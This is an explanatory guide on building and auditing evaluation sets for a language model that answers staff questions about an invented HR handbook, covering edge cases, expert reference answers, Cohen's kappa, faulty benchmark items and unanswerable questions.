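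Suppose Model A answers an employee on day 90 that leave has already started. The team could write ten more questions about other limits in the handbook that use the word "after", such as the end of probation or the deadline for a late expense claim. If Model A fails eight of them, it probably mishandles "after" in general, and a clearer instruction might fix them all. If it gets all ten right, the problem is more likely the wording of the leave rule.

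The new questions should go into a separate list. The team wrote them because Model A had failed a similar one, so adding them to the 20 edge cases would lower Model A's score and make the comparison with Model B unfair.

### Why edge cases get their own score

In the invented results, Model A got 4 of the 70 typical questions and 5 of the 20 edge cases wrong. Its combined score of 81 out of 90 doesn't show this difference. The score would also stay the same if a new version got three more typical questions right and three more edge cases wrong.

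Suppose a model fails only one of the 20 edge cases. If it repeats the mistake when the team asks again, and the reference answer is correct, the company has found a real fault. Any employee who asks that question on day 90 is likely to get the wrong answer, and the company can fix the fault without knowing how common such faults are.

One failure in 20 isn't enough to conclude that the model fails 5% of edge cases. Even if the 20 had been a random sample of the edge cases that staff ask about, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 0.1% to 25%. For Model A, which failed five, it would run from about 9% to 49%.

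Passing every edge case is only weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model that fails 10% of edge cases still has about a 12% chance of passing all 20 in a random sample. Gardner and colleagues say that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power", meaning they can show that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that it has one.

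## How do you get correct answers from experts?

The usual way to get dependable answers is to have two experts answer every question separately, then compare their answers and ask a third person to settle the differences. An HR officer can copy the reference answer to the carry-over question from page 14 of the handbook, but other questions are harder. Two managers disagreed about whether an employee can claim for lunch with a client who used to work at the company, and the team would not have known about the disagreement if it had asked only one of them.

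### From question to recorded answer

Each expert should do the exact kind of work that their questions are about. In the invented company, HR handles leave and the finance team handles expenses, so no one person is an expert on the whole handbook. There is limited evidence that matching experts to subjects helps. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) studied doctors' grading of responses in a large medical test from OpenAI and found no sign that grading within one's own specialty changed how often doctors disagreed. But they had to guess each doctor's specialty from the cases that doctor had received, so they could easily have missed a real effect.

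The experts then need written instructions on which texts they may rely on, what date to assume, how precise to be, and what to do when no answer is possible. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) asked three dictionary editors which meaning a word had in a given sentence. Editors who couldn't answer could say so and specify whether no listed meaning fitted, the list itself was inadequate, or the text was faulty. Without such an option, experts tend to guess, and the team won't discover which questions are unanswerable.

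Experts also need enough context. In "The study focuses on a microbe found on Earth", "the study" could mean a piece of research or the document describing it. The editors chose the document because the next sentence mentions "the report". If an expert needs a second passage of the handbook to answer a question, the model should get that passage too.

It helps if the experts first try the instructions on about ten spare questions and discuss the results. After that, each expert works alone. If the second expert can see the first one's answer, approving it is easier than researching the question, so their agreement is little evidence that the answer is correct. For the same reason, neither should see a model's answer, which may be fluent but wrong. Philippov and colleagues hid the existing label and the other editors' choices from each editor. But their software highlighted the meanings that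 earlier annotators or programs had marked as plausible, and they acknowledge that this may have influenced the editors.

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues had two people answer each question in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). The first person wrote the question and an answer, with a link to the evidence. The second answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept a question only if the answers matched and the evidence came from at least two websites. For *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean counterpart, people from one annotation platform checked questions written on another, which makes the writer and checker less likely to share habits.

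When the two answers differ, someone first checks whether the difference is real. "Five, by 31 March" and "5 days, end of March" are the same answer. Real differences go to a third person, the adjudicator, who sees both answers and their sources and may decide that both are wrong. A vote can replace the adjudicator. Philippov and colleagues decided in advance to keep an item only if at least two of the three editors chose the same meaning. Of 363 difficult items, the editors agreed unanimously on 124 and by two to one on 183, and the other 56 were dropped. A vote is quick and leaves little room for favouritism, but an adjudicator can notice when the outvoted expert is right, for example because only that expert read a relevant footnote.

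The record should keep the source page and date, both original answers and the reason for the decision. Husain's guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* suggests that experts write their reasoning in enough detail for a new employee to understand. For the employee on day 95 who took ten days unpaid, the reason could read "Not yet. Ordinary unpaid days don't count, so today is day 85."

At five minutes per question, 120 questions take each expert ten hours. They should spread the work over several days, since Yan reports that people can miss up to half of the defects after looking at hundreds of samples.

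### Writing an answer that can be graded

A grader who knows nothing about the subject should be able to apply the reference answer, so it should list the forms that count as correct and the near misses that don't. For the carry-over question, "before 1 April" is correct, but "by 1 April" is wrong because it also allows 1 April itself.

Wei and colleagues required their question writers to specify how precise the answer should be, by asking "which city" instead of "where" and "what year" instead of "when". A company that keeps its employees' own wording can't do this, so it has to specify in its reference answers how much detail is enough. If an employee asks when the Christmas shutdown starts, the company should record whether "the week before Christmas" is precise enough.

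Numerical answers need units and sometimes a tolerance. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised part of SimpleQA and added an acceptable range to many of the answers. It generally required an exact match for counts up to 50, and allowed about 1% either way for quantities up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. An answer of 8,333 was wrong under the old grading instructions but is correct under the new range of 8,199 to 8,365.

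For questions about a handbook, the size of a number is a poor guide to how much error to allow. If the relocation allowance is £1,500, an answer of £1,490 is wrong. But if an employee asks roughly what a €200 hotel bill comes to in pounds, the correct answer may vary by a percent or two with the exchange rate.

A long answer can be correct in many different wordings, so the expert lists the points it must contain and the claims it must not make. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* describes a version of this method that is more than twenty years old, in which experts decide which pieces of information matter and a program or model looks for them in each response. HealthBench gives each of its criteria between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points for including something harmful. A record for the handbook might look like this:

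| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | I'm driving to a conference in Lyon next month. How do I claim my costs? |
| Must say | Get your manager's approval before booking; keep itemised receipts; submit the claim within 30 days of returning |
| Must not say | That the UK mileage rate applies; that a card statement can replace a receipt |
| May say | Anything else that doesn't contradict the handbook |
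| Correct if | All three required points are present and neither forbidden claim is |
| Sources | Handbook, pages 31 and 33 |
| Check again by | 1 April 2027, or when either page changes |

The last row is there because correct answers go out of date. SelfAware, a benchmark from 2023, still lists China as the most populous country, although India has overtaken it. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined time-sensitive questions from five well-known benchmarks. Between 24% and 64% of the recorded answers to these questions were out of date by July 2025, according to an automated search that was right about 90% of the time.

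Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by rejecting questions whose answers might change, and *KoSimpleQA* rewrote such questions to refer to a particular time. Neither approach suits the handbook set, because staff often ask about rules that can change and rarely include a date such as "as of 2 November 2026" in their questions. The company can keep the question as it is and put the date in the record.

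*How often do Answers Change?* (2026) proposes sorting questions by how often their answers are likely to change and whether that rate is steady. This is also a sensible way to set review dates. The company might check allowances every April and the definition of a working day every two years. When a rule changes, the team has to update both the supplied passage and the reference answer. Otherwise, the team will mark the model wrong for answering correctly from the old passage.

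### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose that the two experts start by labelling each of the 120 questions as answerable or unanswerable from the handbook. (These figures are invented too.)

| | Second expert: answerable | Second expert: unanswerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert: answerable | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| First expert: unanswerable | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 88 | 32 | 120 |

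They agree on 110 of the 120 questions, or 91.7%. But two people who labelled most questions "answerable" without reading them would also agree quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement comes from each expert's totals. The first expert called 90 of the 120 questions answerable and the second called 88 answerable, so if their choices were unrelated, both would say "answerable" on 90/120 × 88/120 of the questions, or 55.0%. Both would say "unanswerable" on 30/120 × 32/120, or 6.7%. Together that makes 61.7%, and

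kappa = (0.917 − 0.617) / (1 − 0.617) = 0.78.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so these experts are 78% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. With only 120 items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.65 to 0.91.

There is no natural threshold for a good kappa. On Landis and Koch's widely used scale, a kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" agreement. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify broken shoulders, uses that scale but calls its categories arbitrary. Yan calls anything above 0.7 "excellent" and says that kappa between human annotators is often as low as 0.2 or 0.3.

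Kappa also depends on how common each label is. Suppose the experts had again agreed on 110 questions, but had both called 108 of them answerable and only two unanswerable, and had split the other ten evenly. Raw agreement would still be 91.7%, but chance agreement would be 89.0% and kappa only 0.24. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports the same pattern among doctors grading two weak models. Most of the responses were incorrect, so the doctors agreed often but had a lower kappa. It is best to publish the whole table so that readers can see how common each label was.

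Kappa corrects for chance agreement and is designed for choices from a short list of labels. When two experts independently write an answer such as "five days, by 31 March", they are very unlikely to match by chance, so the percentage of matching answers is enough. The team should calculate agreement from the answers experts give before any discussion, because afterwards they will agree on nearly everything.

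### Agreeing on a wrong answer

Two experts can agree on every label, giving a kappa of 1, and still be wrong. Both may have an old copy of the handbook, or may have learned the same mistaken rule from the same manager. SimpleQA required two matching answers, but when a third person answered 1,000 of its questions, about 3% turned out to be faulty. One question was about the year an exhibition displayed John Lennon's Rolls-Royce, but the car was displayed there in both 2014 and 2015. Two people can agree on an answer like this because each stopped looking after finding the same year.

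When an expert disagrees with the reference answer, the expert may be wrong, so it helps to show experts the reasoning after they have answered. GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, did this in 2023. A specialist wrote each question and explained the answer. A second specialist in the same field tried the question and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. The specialists who tried the questions chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. After reading the explanations, they recognised that some of their differing answers were clear mistakes. Excluding those mistakes raised the figure to 74%.

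Three people with comparable training in other fields then tried each question. They could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average, but got only 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing among the four options. The gap between the two groups showed that the questions needed specialist knowledge that searching could not easily replace. It didn't prove that every answer was correct, and with the experts at 74%, a good many items could still be doubtful.

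If the evaluation set is based on an HR handbook, a careful colleague from outside HR should be able to answer nearly every answerable question by reading the supplied passage. If that colleague gets one wrong, the reference answer may depend on something HR staff know that isn't in the handbook.

### One trusted expert or several?

Two experts and an adjudicator cost more than many teams want to spend, and some practitioners think the extra people do harm. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, advise most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one expert as a "benevolent dictator" who decides what counts as a good response, which avoids conflicting labels and long arguments. They think a team that needs five experts to judge one conversation may have made its product too broad. For large organisations and those that work across several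 fields or cultures, they recommend having people label the same examples separately, measure their agreement with kappa, discuss the differences and repeat until agreement is consistently high. Their advice is about people who judge a model's responses, but teams face much the same choice when deciding who writes reference answers.

Several experts are better than one because a single expert's scores look consistent even when a colleague would have given quite different ones. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then rated the responses on eight five-point scales. The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in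 scores that comes from real differences between the responses. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the common minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts.

One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 on the scale for how clearly a response set out the chatbot's limits. In an interview, this psychiatrist said that a high score required the chatbot to remind the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Their average scores on this scale were 2.1 and 3.8, so if a company had hired only one of them, its conclusion would have depended on which one.

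Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects different clinical philosophies and that better measurement can't resolve it. That seems too pessimistic for this scale. The two psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help, even if they still disagreed about which matters. Narrower questions do seem to help. In *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental health chatbots, clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 using a rubric with narrowed questions in a set flow. The two studies used different conversations and measures, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

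People disagree about whether one expert is enough, largely because some experts set the standard and others report facts. If a customer service director decides how apologetic a chatbot should be, that decision is the standard, and a second opinion can't show that it is wrong. One expert is enough in that case, and also suits a team that mainly wants to find failures and can correct a bad label soon afterwards. But an expert who says how many days of leave carry over can be wrong. A second person is worth adding where a wrong reference answer could hurt someone, where the profession is divided, or where the score will decide which model to buy.

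The handbook company could combine the two approaches. The head of HR would be responsible for the leave answers and the finance manager for the expenses answers. A second person would independently answer all 20 edge cases and a random sample of 30 typical questions. If the second person agreed with the responsible expert on all 30, they would probably disagree on fewer than 10% of typical questions overall. If they disagreed on four or five of the 30, the company should pay for a second answer to every question.

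### When the experts still disagree

Sometimes two competent people read the same page, discuss it and still give different answers. Before choosing between them, the adjudicator should find out why they differ. Often the question is at fault. In HealthBench, doctors disagreed about whether a response met a given criterion in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. Borgohain and Mariathas looked more closely at 8,526 cases that other doctors had sorted by type of uncertainty:

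| Kind of question | Cases in which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| Information missing or wording ambiguous | 28.0% |
| Medical knowledge itself uncertain | 13.4% |
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |

Real medical uncertainty hardly affected how often doctors disagreed, perhaps because they can agree that the evidence is unclear and that a good response should say so. Missing information roughly doubled the rate of disagreement. A team can often supply that information, but this won't remove most disagreements, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation.

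What the company should do depends on the cause:

| Why the experts differ | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The question leaves out a fact | "How many days' leave do I get?" One expert assumed full-time hours and the other part-time. | Add the working hours to the question |
| Both answers are right | "How do I report that I'm ill?" The handbook allows a phone call or an online form. | Accept either answer |
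| The handbook doesn't settle the matter | "Can I claim for lunch with a client who used to work here?" | Move it to the unanswerable items until finance decides |
| The answer is a matter of judgement | "Is £90 a reasonable price for a client dinner for two?" | Ask more people and record how many gave each answer |

If, in practice, staff don't give their hours when they ask how much leave they get, the original wording can stay in the set as an unanswerable item, with a question about their hours as the reference answer. The client lunch question also shows the company that its handbook needs a new sentence.

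Suppose five managers consider the £90 dinner and three would approve it. A model that answers "yes" agrees with the majority, but marking "no" as wrong would hide that two managers would refuse the claim. Borgohain and Mariathas point out that keeping the full spread of opinion lets evaluators distinguish a model that is wrong from one that sides with a minority of experts. The company could report disputed items separately, or accept only responses that say the decision is up to the manager. Two experts are too few for this, because a one-to-one split doesn't show which view is more common. In HealthBench, 94% of cases had only two graders.

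In the handbook set, the adjudicator decided that six of the ten disputed questions were answerable and four were not, which gives the final 90 answerable and 30 unanswerable questions. The company should make these decisions before it runs either model, so that the results can't influence them.

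## How often are reference answers wrong, and how are the errors found?

Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly, but 5% of the reference answers are wrong. In a set of 400 questions, 380 have correct reference answers, and the model gets 361 of these right and 19 wrong. On the other 20, it gives 19 correct answers and one wrong answer, and the grader marks all 20 wrong because none match the reference. The model scores 361 out of 400, or about 90%, and nearly half of its 39 apparent errors are correct answers.

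The problem grows as models improve. A model that is right 99% of the time would score about 94% on a set with the same share of wrong references, and more than four-fifths of its apparent errors would be correct answers. A team reading the failures to find out what to fix would spend most of its time on answers that need no fixing.

The calculation assumes that the model's answer never matches a wrong reference answer. In practice they often match, which raises the score but makes the wrong reference answers harder to find.

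### Fifteen old benchmarks, checked by hand

Vendrow and colleagues used models to decide which questions people should check. They drew random samples from the larger benchmarks, gave each question to several leading models, and inspected by hand every question where at least one model's answer differed from the recorded one. If only the recorded answer was wrong, they corrected it. If the question itself was ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete, they removed it. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten stalls of cows and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

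| Benchmarks | Questions | Removed | Relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP (simpler word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| Four other mathematics tests | 712 | 23 | 3 |
| Three logic tests | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| TabFact (reading tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Three reading tests | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |

Of these 3,062 questions, 336 (11%) were faulty. The reading tests had the most faults, largely because many of their questions had too many acceptable answers to list. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of the 600 questions in the fifteenth benchmark, which has yes-or-no questions about photographs. That figure overstates the faults, because they discarded both photographs in a pair whenever one was ambiguous.

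Two counts put GSM8K's fault rate at about 9%, though people often quote 5%. Vendrow and colleagues report 27 faulty questions out of 300, which is 9%, and Stanford AI Lab reports 88 invalid questions out of 997, which is nearly 9%. Both sources still give the rate as 5%.

Faulty items caused most of the models' apparent errors on eight of the 14 text benchmarks. They caused 77% of the apparent errors on SVAMP and 48% on GSM8K, but only 10% on Winograd and 5% on a test of high-school mathematics. After the cleaning, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark. One question said that stirring coffee with a pen was a bad idea "because it got full of ink". Most of the models answered that "it" was the pen rather than the coffee. The models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are now only of historical interest.

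On GSM8K, the models averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the cleaned version, so the 27 faulty questions caused only about five errors per model. On the other 22 or so, a typical model gave the recorded answer, often probably because the question had two readings and the model chose the one the question's writer intended. An auditor who checked only one model's failures would therefore have found about a fifth of the faults. Vendrow and colleagues found more because they used several models, and they still call their count "only a lower bound".

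### Whose fault is a failure?

Harder questions are more difficult to write correctly, and fewer people can spot the mistakes. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, examined six physics benchmarks because physicists who used current models in their work found them much better than the published scores suggested. Faculty members and graduate researchers, most of them at Yale, sorted each apparent failure into one of three categories:

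- model error: the question and reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong;
- grader error: the question and reference answer are sound and the model's answer is correct, but the grader rejected it;
- benchmark error: the reference answer is wrong, or the question is ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

For four of the benchmarks, they reviewed only the questions that GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, had failed.

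| Benchmark | Questions | Failures reviewed | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |

In the first three benchmarks, which draw on public exercises and exams, 148 of the 152 failures were not the model's fault. In 91 of these, the grader rejected a correct answer, usually because it was in a different mathematical form. The other 57 came from faulty questions, so at least 19% of the 300 were faulty. One PRISM-Physics question asked for an electron's time of flight and offered three options, but gave no distance or speed. In HLE-Physics, which experts wrote from scratch, at least 43% of the questions were faulty.

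The reviewers of these four benchmarks were doctoral students, who saw the model's response and a preliminary review written by an AI. Seeing these could have made them more likely to side with the model. When two of them reviewed the same question, they chose different categories in 56 of 196 cases. In 34 of those, they disagreed only about whether the grader or the benchmark item was at fault, and in the other 22 (11% of all cases) they disagreed about whether the model was. The split between grader and benchmark errors is therefore less certain than the finding that few of the failures were the model's.

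### What happened to the scores

GPT-5.6-Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions. The removal alone could account for the whole rise, since 47.3% of 202 questions is about 95 correct answers, and 95 out of the remaining 116 would be 82%. (This is approximate, because the team used separate runs to choose the questions for review.) Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that the two scores are for different sets of questions, but add that the model had often solved the removed questions correctly. That is a good reason to distrust the 47.3%, but 78.7% isn't a fair estimate either, because they removed only questions on which this model had been marked wrong.

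Their work on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 problems about the theory of solids and liquids, is stronger evidence. Specialists reviewed every question, whether or not the model had passed it, and found faults in 30. They repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% with the same grading method and almost the same questions. A repair can make a question easier, but Ansari and colleagues say theirs only corrected errors and supplied missing assumptions. In another benchmark, a question that needed a similar repair had not specified which of two common conventions to use, and the two gave energies that differed by a factor of four.

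HLE-Physics is part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole test in *HLE-Verified*, using outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own reviewers. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. The revised and unsettled questions make up 73% of the test, but not all of their answers were wrong, because some revisions changed only the accompanying explanation, which doesn't affect scores. After the revisions, the models' accuracy rose by an average of 7 to 10 percentage points on the full test, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been faulty.

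The seven models for which Zhai and colleagues list scores stayed in the same order, except for two that had been tied. Faulty items are more likely to change a ranking when the scores are close. Stanford AI Lab reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second on GSM8K after corrections, although many of the faults were in the grading. In the invented handbook results, Model A answered nine more of the answerable questions correctly than Model B. Four faulty items could not reverse that order, even if correcting each one took a mark from A and gave one to B. If the gap were two questions, correcting a single faulty item could produce a tie.

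These fault rates come from older or very difficult tests. The rate was about 3% in SimpleQA, which required two matching answers. A handbook set with two careful experts should be closer to 3%, which would mean three or four faulty items out of 120.

### Screening items by their pattern of results

Rechecking all 14,000 questions in a benchmark such as MMLU would take too much work, so researchers look for questions with suspicious results. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each question, where 1 marks a correct response and 0 a wrong one. On a sound question, the models that do well on the whole test should do better than the rest. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, the recorded answer may be wrong. A program can find such questions by calculating the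 correlation between the results on each question and the models' total scores, then flagging the questions where it is negative. The method also flags questions whose results don't fit with those on other questions.

Truong and colleagues applied several of these statistics to nine benchmarks, and experts checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each. On the benchmark where the method was most accurate, 84% of the flagged questions were faulty. No single statistic found all the faults. The method assumes that the test measures one general ability, so it could wrongly flag a sound question about leave in a set mostly about expenses.

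They also had OpenAI's o1 model review 100 GSM8K questions before a person did, and report that its verdicts were 98% precise. About 30 of the 100 were invalid, but nearly all of these had grading problems, such as a program that accepted "4" and rejected "$4.00". About one had a wrong reference answer and about one had an ambiguous question, so the trial barely tests whether a model can find wrong reference answers.

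Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use a more elaborate version of the same idea. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, describes each question by a curve:

chance of matching the reference = *c* + (*d* − *c*) × σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A very weak model matches the reference with probability *c*, for example by guessing, and a very strong one with probability *d*. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each question twice, once with *d* = 1 and once with *d* = 0. If the second curve fits better, stronger models are less likely to match the reference, and they flag the question for review.

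They tested the method with 114 models and about 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks. One question they found, originally from GSM8K, is about Marin and Nancy, who each eat four apples a day. The recorded total for 30 days is 150, and the correct answer, 240, isn't even among the options. Land and Bikel compared their method with a simple count of how often the ten strongest models disagree with the reference:

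| Models available | Faulty among the top 100, item response theory | Faulty among the top 100, simple count |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With seven models, the simple count covers all seven and does slightly better. A company with a handful of models can therefore skip the statistics and look at the items on which the models disagree with the reference. The percentages are somewhat uncertain because another language model, GPT-5.4, decided which items were faulty. The researchers reviewed many of the flagged items and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a reference answer when the question was a matter of taste.

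### Why a flag is only a reason to look

The same approach did much worse in cybersecurity. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on eight benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They flagged a question if at least half of the models gave the same answer and it differed from the reference. This produced 1,140 flags. An automated checker with access to official security sources then examined 998 of them:

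| Checker's verdict | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer correct | 653 | 65.4% |
| Reference answer wrong, models right | 238 | 23.8% |
| Both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

Two people reviewed 50 of the checker's verdicts and confirmed 46. One real fault was in a question about a data packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of content, whose length was recorded as 60 bytes instead of 52. But always replacing the reference with the models' answer would have introduced more than twice as many errors as it removed. The models' disagreement determined which questions the checker reviewed, so the 23.8% is not the fault rate of the benchmarks.

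The difference from the earlier results probably has several causes. Truong and colleagues' figure covers only the 50 most suspicious questions in their best benchmark, while Berriche and colleagues checked most of the items they flagged. Four of the ten cybersecurity models were specialised models, most of them small, and a majority vote counts weak and strong models equally. Models can also make the same mistake. Land and Bikel found this in GPQA, the difficult science test, where weak models guessed almost at random and strong ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. The results alone can't distinguish this from a wrong reference answer.

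A handbook question could easily have this problem. If both models tell an employee on day 90 that leave has already started, they may have misread "after 90 days" in the same way, and the only way to find out is to check the handbook.

### What an audit of failures misses

Auditing only the answers marked wrong can raise the score but never lower it. Auditors may re-mark an answer as right or remove the item from the total, but they never check for wrong answers that the grader accepted.

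Model A's invented score of 81 out of 90 assumes that all the reference answers are correct. Suppose instead that three of its nine apparent errors were correct answers, and that in four of its 81 passes the model and the reference shared the same mistake. The score then depends on what the team checks:

| What the team does | Model A's score |
|---|---|
| Checks nothing | 81 of 90 (90.0%) |
| Checks the failures and drops the three faulty items | 81 of 87 (93.1%) |
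| Checks the failures and corrects the three references | 84 of 90 (93.3%) |
| Checks every item and corrects all seven references | 80 of 90 (88.9%) |

In this example, checking only the failures makes the score less accurate than not checking at all. Checking only Model A's failures would also be unfair to Model B, since some of B's answers marked wrong may have been correct too.

Dropping items also tends to make the set easier. If all three dropped items were edge cases, only 17 edge cases would remain. Repairing an item is better than dropping it, unless nobody can write a defensible answer.

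Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine benchmarks in which a model applies written rules to particular cases, much as the handbook assistant does. They found several faults that let wrong responses pass. In one task, an AI agent had to schedule requests no more than an hour apart, but the checking program allowed 24 hours, so it accepted a schedule with a two-hour gap. In another, the agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether their budgets covered it. Test replies that gave the right cost but the wrong conclusion about the budget received full marks.

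A correct reference answer can also rest on wrong reasoning. In one tax case, the program that calculated the answer counted a dependent twice and left out the taxpayer's own allowance. The mistakes cancelled out, so the total exemption was still the correct $4,000. A variation with two dependents would expose the error. A reviewer should therefore trace each answer back to the rule rather than just confirm the final figure.

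Statistical screening also cannot detect a wrong reference answer when every model gives that same answer. Land and Bikel had to set aside 1,685 questions before fitting their curves because every ordinary language model had given the same answer. For most of these questions, that answer matched the reference, so any errors in those references would have gone undetected.

### Auditing a set of 120 items

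The remedy is to check a random sample of the passes as well as the failures. For the handbook set, this takes less than a day.

1. **Compare related items.** Before running a model, someone sorts the items by handbook page and looks for reference answers that contradict each other. In one of the benchmarks that Xiao and Cai audited, 279 groups of identical cases had conflicting answers.
2. **List the disagreements.** Model A departs from the expected response on 33 of the 120 items and Model B on 21. Depending on how much these overlap, between 42 and 54 items need checking. The list includes B's abstentions on answerable questions, since the passage may lack a needed fact, and A's definite answers to unanswerable ones, since the handbook may contain the answer after all.
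3. **Add 30 random items from the rest.** The team mixes these in with the others, so that the reviewer can't tell which items the models failed.
4. **Answer each item afresh.** The reviewer should be someone who didn't write the reference answers, and should work from the handbook before seeing either the reference or the models' responses. Ansari and colleagues took a similar precaution on two of their benchmarks, where they asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution.
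5. **Follow each fault to its source.** If an expert misread a rule, every item that depends on the rule may be wrong. In a tax benchmark that Xiao and Cai examined, the program that produced the answers ignored the instruction to enter zero when a result was negative. That one omission made 27 of the 300 reference answers wrong.
6. **Correct and regrade.** If only the reference answer changes, the team can regrade the stored responses of both models. If the question or the supplied text changes, both models have to answer again.

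At five minutes per item, sampling takes six or seven hours, while checking the whole set takes ten. A team that can spare the extra time should check every item. Sampling saves much more time in a set of several hundred items.

Suppose 72 items are left after the team has listed the disagreements, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 30. If six of the 72 were faulty, the sample would miss all six only about 3% of the time. A sample without faults is therefore good evidence that few of the items are faulty, though two or three still could be. If the reviewer finds even one fault, the team should check the other 42 items.

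Reviewers make mistakes too. When Vendrow and colleagues compared their work with MMLU-Redux, an earlier correction of the MMLU benchmark by 14 experts, the two agreed on 99 of 100 shared questions. On the other question, one of the experts had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Xiao and Cai rejected one of their own proposed corrections after rereading the source. A second person should therefore approve every change, and the company should record the old answer, the new one and the reason. It should report its score before and after the corrections, and how many items it checked, corrected and dropped.

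## How do you write questions the model should decline to answer?

The most reliable way to write these questions is to take one that the handbook answers, delete a fact the answer depends on, and check that nobody can still answer it. The new question also needs a reference answer, and "I don't know" alone is rarely the best one. The answer should tell an employee who asked a vague question what to add, or correct an employee who misread a rule.

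### Six kinds of unanswerable question

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, assembled 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, and sorted them into six kinds. An employee might ask each kind like this (the handbook and its rules are invented):

| Kind | Employee's question | Ideal response |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Will the mileage rate go up next April? | Gives the current rate and explains that the handbook has no later one |
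| False premise | When do the ten days I carried over expire? | Corrects the mistake: the limit is five days, to be taken by 31 March |
| Outdated information | Has the new parental leave policy started yet? (The supplied page dates from January and promises a policy "later this year".) | Gives the date of the page and suggests asking HR |
| Subjective | Should I take my leave in August or save it for Christmas? | Leaves the choice to the employee and gives any rule that limits it |
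| Missing context | How much leave do contractors get? | Explains that the handbook covers only employees |
| Unclear intent | What's the deadline? | Asks whether the employee means an expense claim or carried-over leave |

Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the kinds overlap and don't cover every case, so the label matters less than the reference answer. The handbook set should consist mainly of questions with missing context, unclear intent or false premises, because staff are likely to ask these by accident and few will ask an HR assistant about their own preferences.

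A question can contain a false claim and still be answerable. In the edge case about the mistaken manager, the employee only wants to know whether leave has started by day 70, and the answer is no. The question about ten carried-over days can't be answered, because those days don't exist.

The set needs several kinds of questions the model should decline, because a model may handle one kind well and another badly. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, abstained on 95% of the *AbstentionBench* questions about outdated information but only 53% of those with a false premise. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. The models abstained 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the scene, but only 2.6% of the time when it was unclear which object the instruction referred to.

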